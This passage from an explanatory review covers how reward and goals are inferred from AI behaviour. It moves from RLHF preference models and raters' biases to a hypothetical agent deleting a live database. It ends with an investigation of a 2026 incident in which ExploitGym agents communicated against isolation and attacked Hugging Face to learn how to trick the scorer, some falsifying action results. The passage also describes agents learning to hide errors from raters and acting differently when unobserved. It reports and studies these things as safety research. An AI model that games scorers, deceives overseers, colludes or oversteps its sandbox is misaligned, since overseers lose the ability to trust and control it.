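Here *V*\* is the highest *Q*\* in a state. The rater is more likely to choose the segment with less regret, again by the logistic formula.

To test this, the researchers taught people a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards expressed as amounts of money. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move usually cost 1 or 2. After the researchers removed participants who misunderstood the game, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained. Regret predicted these preferences better than summed reward did, with a log loss of 0.57 against 0.62, while guessing scored 0.69. The difference was modest, and both models left much of the variation unexplained.

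The regret model also needed less data to produce good policies. When the researchers split the preferences into sets of about 18 to 90, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model. With sets of about 180 or more, both models always produced them. However, the researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without that data it did worse than a random policy.

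The two-route problem shows what happens when an observer mistakes regret for reward. Suppose a rater compares single steps by their regret. Going short has a regret of 0.62, while going long and taking any exit have none. An observer who assumes summed reward and knows that going short gives 1 will infer a reward of 1.62 for taking the long road and 1.62 for each exit. The long road still ranks first, but the observer will send the traveler down it even if a landslide blocks it.

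In general, such an observer infers the optimal advantage, *Q*\* − *V*\*, plus a constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. The optimal advantage is the true reward with potential shaping that uses *V*\* as the potential. Without the constant, it therefore ranks all policies correctly in the original environment.

The constant can change the ranking if trips differ in length. If each exit gives a reward of 1.0, the short road is better, but the same observer infers rewards of 0.9 for the long road and 1.0 for each exit. The long road then seems worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.8, because the traveler collects the constant twice.

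The constant causes problems even when raters do add up rewards. If all segments have the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the raters' choices. Knox and colleagues describe a task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. A reward of +1 per step would fit the same comparisons, but the agent would then do best by never reaching the goal.

For complete responses to a single prompt, the choice between regret and summed reward makes no difference. Both responses start from the same *V*\*, which cancels, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. The choice could matter if raters judged unfinished parts of a long task. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also notes that the main method for fine-tuning language models follows from either assumption. It considers influencing raters to judge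 the way the algorithm assumes, instead of changing the preference model.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters may also judge outcomes they can't fully see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe an AI agent that installs two pieces of software while a rater reads the log. Installing the first gives a reward of 1. The agent can then stop or try to install the second, which adds 10 to the reward if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure subtracts 6.

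The log looks the same whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. If the rater thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure, such a log seems worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2. The table assumes the second installation works half the time.

| What the agent does after the first installation | True expected return | Expected return as the rater judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
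| Tries the second and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the second and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The agent therefore learns from the rater's comparisons to hide errors. A logged failure is worth −4, and a log with no second installation seems worth 1 − 6*p*, where *p* is the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure. The log with no second installation looks better whenever *p* is below 5/6, about 83%. This mistake changes the ranking, and no choice of β can correct it, because β affects only the size of the inferred differences.

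Raters who are too suspicious can also mislead the agent. Suppose the second installation works only 10% of the time and *p* is 90%. Stopping is best, but to raters it seems worth −4.4, while trying and logging errors is worth −2.5. The agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because stopping looks like a cover-up. Lang and colleagues compare a policy that looks best to raters but isn't with a truly best policy that doesn't look best to them. They prove that the first policy either makes raters overestimate results more than the second does or gives up real reward to keep them from underestimating.

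An observer who knows the rater's beliefs can do better. In four simulated cases, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck, because the comparisons didn't determine which policy was best. In that case, the log of a successful installation is the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the observer can infer only an average of the rewards for those two outcomes from comparisons, and the inferred reward could still favor suppression.

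They prove that when no such ambiguity remains, a small error about the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. Like the positive theorem of Hong and colleagues, this result helps only if the feedback would identify the answer under the right model. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows when this condition holds, assuming that the observer knows everything about how the rater gives feedback except what the rater values.

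### Lowering β for suspect answers

Cognitive biases can make most raters choose the wrong answer even when they have all the relevant information. In a well-known experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had been an activist as a student. Most judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If three quarters of raters make this mistake, the Bradley–Terry rule gives the wrong answer a reward that is higher by (ln 3)/β, or about 1.10/β, so the wrong answer ranks first for every positive β.

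Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability *D* that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then

$$\beta=\sigma\big(k(\theta-D)\big).$$

The threshold θ and steepness *k* set how quickly β falls as the suspected bias rises. Suppose the biased choices get a value β<sub>b</sub> and the correct ones get β<sub>c</sub>. If Δ is the inferred advantage of the correct answer, training with three biased choices for every correct one maximizes

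$$\tfrac14\log\sigma(\beta_c\Delta)+\tfrac34\log\sigma(-\beta_b\Delta).$$

At Δ = 0, the slope is positive only if β<sub>c</sub> is more than three times β<sub>b</sub>, so the ranking reverses only if the judge clearly separates the two kinds of choices.

The main test used questions designed to trigger 29 types of bias, with simulated raters who chose the biased answer in a set proportion of cases. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, used it to fine-tune a language model, and measured how often the language model answered 2,900 new questions correctly. Before fine-tuning, it was correct 42.4% of the time.

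| Biased choices per correct choice | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased choices per correct one, fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, or choosing it at random, also gave less than 2%. On a smaller dataset, the adjusted version scored 49.2% and the others about 9 to 10%. But with only 21 test questions, the adjusted version's gain over the original model wasn't statistically significant.

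Horter and colleagues describe β as the rater's rationality, but their β depends on which answer the rater chose, so the formula no longer gives valid probabilities. For example, the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1.16 when Δ is 1, β<sub>c</sub> is 0.9 and β<sub>b</sub> is 0.2. The method is better understood as giving less weight to suspect choices, and it works by adding the judge's opinion to the data. Compared with a fixed β, it raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four where the judge was right less than 55% of the time.

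Setting up the judge required some correct answers. The researchers used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find the types for which the judge's scores pointed the wrong way, and reversed those scores. They then chose the θ and *k* whose results best separated correct answers from biased ones. Both steps are possible for questions that have a right answer, like the one about Linda, but would be much harder for matters of taste, where a disagreement between the judge and a rater may only reflect different preferences.

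## 2024 to 2026: inferring the goals of an AI system that did harm

People may need to infer a trained AI system's goals, especially after it has done harm. An observer who assumes the system knew what its actions would cause will conclude that it wanted the outcome, or at least didn't mind it, while one who allows for a false belief may infer a harmless goal from the same actions.

### A hypothetical deleted database

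Suppose a company asks an AI agent to free up space on a server, and the agent deletes the live customer database. Assume the agent is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and consider two possible reward functions, both of which give 0 for leaving the database alone. The destructive one gives 2 for deleting live data and 0 for deleting an unused copy. The careful one gives 2 for deleting an unused copy, because that frees up space, and −10 for deleting live data.

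One observer assumes that the agent knew the database was live. A destructive agent would then delete it with probability 88%, and a careful one with probability 0.005%, so the deletion is about 19,000 times as likely under the destructive reward. Another observer assumes that the agent mistook the database for an unused copy. A careful agent would then delete it with probability 88%, while a destructive one, seeing nothing to gain, would delete it with probability 50%. The same deletion is now weak evidence that the agent is careful, since it is only 1.8 times as likely under the careful reward.

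Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior alone can't identify the right explanation, but an investigator who can narrow the explanations to a short list can look for tests that distinguish between them. The table adds an indifferent agent, which gets a reward of 2 for freeing up space no matter what it deletes, and a careful agent that knew the database was live and deleted it by a random slip. Each cell gives the probability of deletion.

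| Explanation | Same situation again | The agent learns that the database is live | The agent knows that the database is an unused copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive, knew it was live | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| Indifferent, knew it was live | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Careful, thought it was a copy | 88% | 0.005% | 88% |
| Careful, knew it was live but slipped | 0.005% | 0.005% | 88% |

A second deletion in the same situation practically rules out a slip, but further repeats can't separate the other three explanations. If the agent stops deleting once its belief is corrected, it was a careful agent that made a mistake. To tell a destructive agent from an indifferent one, the investigator has to change the environment and offer the agent copies that really are unused. If the agent deletes 18 of 20 copies, indifference is about 1,500 times as likely as destructiveness.

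The answer affects what the company should do next, because better labels on its databases would have stopped the mistaken agent but not the indifferent one. The tests can also mislead. Telling an agent that a database is live hints that it should leave the database alone, so an indifferent agent that takes the hint would look careful. A destructive agent that suspects a test might also hold back until it thinks the test is over.

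### Recovering the reward used in training

In the database example, the investigator started with a short list of rewards. Two studies searched a much wider range, using language models whose training reward the researchers already knew.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to supply the reward. They then looked for a reward that scored non-toxic text from the trained model above toxic text from the model before this training. They used a margin between the demonstrator's behavior and the alternatives, as Ng and Russell's program does, so their method assumes that the trained model's text is better.

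The inferred rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. When the smaller model's original training had gone badly, accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest using the method to diagnose poor training. However, an investigator who doesn't know what a system was supposed to learn has no labels to measure accuracy against. The researchers also chose toxic text for one side of each comparison and non-toxic text for the other, so the data already contained much of the answer.

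Joselowitz and colleagues saved the inferred reward at 60 points during the fitting. Eight of these rewards classified sentences about equally well but scored them differently. Some heavily penalized toxic text, while others gave high scores to non-toxic text. The researchers consider this ambiguity a strength, because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. That is reasonable for training another model, but in an investigation of a model's goals, the choice would reflect the investigator's preferences instead of the model's.

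Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. They pair a response from the trained model with one from the original model to the same prompt, and apply the Bradley–Terry rule with a fixed β, as if the trained model had preferred its own response. It never made such a choice, but the rule can still be correct. Ideal training with a penalty of weight λ multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to *e*<sup>r/λ</sup>. If someone shuffles one response from each model, the probability that *y*<sub>1</sub> came from the trained model π and *y*<sub>2</sub> from the original model π<sub>ref</sub> is

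$$\frac{\pi(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}{\pi(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)\,\pi(y_2)}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\lambda}\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry rule with β = 1/λ, so the behavior model is right if training reached its optimum. Real training may not reach it.

The inferred reward picked out the trained model's response in 75.2% of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77.3% for one with 8 billion. On a second task, where training rewarded helpfulness, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%. Even the true reward might not do much better, since the two responses in a pair are sometimes equally good.

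To reduce the ambiguity, Bou and colleagues updated their distribution in five rounds, each with new data. The final distribution was much narrower than the distribution from a single round, but the accuracy was almost the same (75.2% against 76.0%). They interpret the narrowing as progress in identifying the reward. But the narrowing is weak evidence that the reward is right, because more data can also narrow the distribution around a wrong reward, as happened with the observer of the hyperbolic traveler.

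Bou and colleagues got better evidence by training new models on the inferred rewards. A model trained on the average reward after one round avoided toxic words by writing meaningless fragments. Models trained on the rewards from later rounds wrote coherent text, and their toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward.

Both studies recover a reward that explains how training changed a model's text, but the trained model may be pursuing something else that earned the same reward. If every database that agents could delete in training were an unused copy, an indifferent agent and a careful one would score equally well. They would behave differently only when they encountered a live database.

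### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Another approach looks at how much a system's failures vary when researchers repeat the same task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether failures look more like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like accidents. They split a model's error into bias, which is how far its average behavior is from the correct answer, and variance, which is how much its behavior differs between attempts:

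$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i\text{variance}_i}{\sum_i\text{error}_i},$$

where the sums run over the tasks *i*. Suppose a model fails a pass-or-fail task in a fraction *p* of its attempts. With squared error, which the researchers use for coding tasks, its error is *p*, its squared bias is *p*² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). A model that always fails half of the tasks and never fails the rest has an error-incoherence of 0. A model that fails every task half of the time has the same total error but an error-incoherence of 0.5.

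Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same task were also more incoherent than shorter ones, with similar accuracy.

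Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a simple function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal.

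Inconsistent failures count against some explanations. If the database agent deletes live data in 1 of 100 identical runs, it isn't the destructive agent in the table, which would do so in about 88. But inconsistent failures don't show that an agent has no goal. A Boltzmann-rational traveler who goes long on 65% of trips has a definite reward, and her inconsistency lets an observer measure it. An agent might also have a destructive goal and act on it only in the 1% of runs where it thinks nobody is watching, which would make its error-incoherence on that task 99%.

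Consistent failures don't establish a harmful goal either. For a single pass-or-fail task, error-incoherence is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the failure rate. The destructive, indifferent and mistaken agents each delete the database 88% of the time, so error-incoherence is 12% for all three. Hägele and colleagues equate failures dominated by bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, but a stable false belief also produces bias.

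Their results also provide little evidence about systems that developers trained on the wrong reward. Bias can come from a model's failure to learn its training objective or from a mistake in the objective itself. The researchers believe their tasks involved no serious mistakes in the objective, but worry that such mistakes, where they exist, would come to dominate the errors of more capable models.

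### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

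*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, which ExploitGym's creators estimate is true of 30 to 40% of its target programs.

Days before the attack, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden string for any task, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. They still saw a need to study the scorer because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the string. Their mistake resembles that of the person who walks to a closed café. The investigators could see it because they had the agents' written reasoning. An observer who saw only the agents'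 actions could easily have assumed that they knew the scorer would accept the string, and concluded that they wanted access to Hugging Face for its own sake.

The evidence for the agents' main motive is less certain than the evidence for this belief. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. The model judged that about 60% mainly wanted to understand or access the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. But 97 of the 100 showed some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records, so the result depends on how the model weighed two motives that most agents had. Wijk and colleagues didn't check these classifications in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

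Other evidence supports their conclusion. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for legitimate solutions. One of the main coordinators seemed to lose interest in the attack after other agents found no link between Hugging Face and the test's target programs. However, its record ends soon afterward, so it may instead have run out of budget.

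A desire to pass their own tasks doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail, to get information for the others. In several cases, the agents thought they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the hidden string, so they believed they had little to lose. One OpenAI researcher also pointed out that some of the agents' training had taught them to collaborate. The investigation did not cover whether that training caused the behavior.

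The false belief about the scorer helps explain the attack but doesn't make it an innocent mistake. Agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task, and some questioned whether they were ethical. One refused to take part, but such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. The agents were closer to the indifferent agent in the database example than to the destructive or mistaken one.

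### What an investigator can do that an observer cannot

The investigators' main advantage over a pure observer was access to the agents' reasoning, in about 1,300 transcripts. Written reasoning may leave out what drives a decision, or a system may write it with a reader in mind. These agents seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning, and a search found no attempts to manipulate it. But in about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had falsified the results of actions. All the examples the investigators found were obvious small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

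The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to review them, though it was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and the investigators worry that its summaries were too charitable. They also couldn't rule out that it lied.

A more direct test would have been to correct the agents' belief by telling them that the scorer checked only the hidden string, then rerun them. Agents whose goal was to pass should then submit the string and stop, while agents whose goal was access to Hugging Face should carry on. The investigators couldn't try this because about 95% of the agents were copies of an internal model that OpenAI had deactivated. A rerun would also have had to recreate the group. More than 90% of the agents active on the message board at the time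 joined the attack, many of them soon after reading about others' progress, so their decisions can't be counted as 700 independent pieces of evidence about the model's goals.

Testing the agents in altered environments could show whether they would do worse things in other circumstances, but the agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants full investigations, which could take weeks or months, to answer it and establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior. The test results would be hard to interpret because the agents put great effort into working out how OpenAI was evaluating them and might behave differently if they recognized a test.

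Researchers with access to the database agent's internal activity could train a detector to tell whether the agent believed the database was live. They would first need examples where they knew what the agent believed, and the detector might fail in a situation unlike those examples. Earlier versions of a model are also useful, since the methods of Joselowitz and Bou both compare a model before and after training. Training records could show whether developers had rewarded cheating on impossible tasks. That would help explain where the agents' aim came from, but a system can learn to pursue something other than what its developers rewarded.
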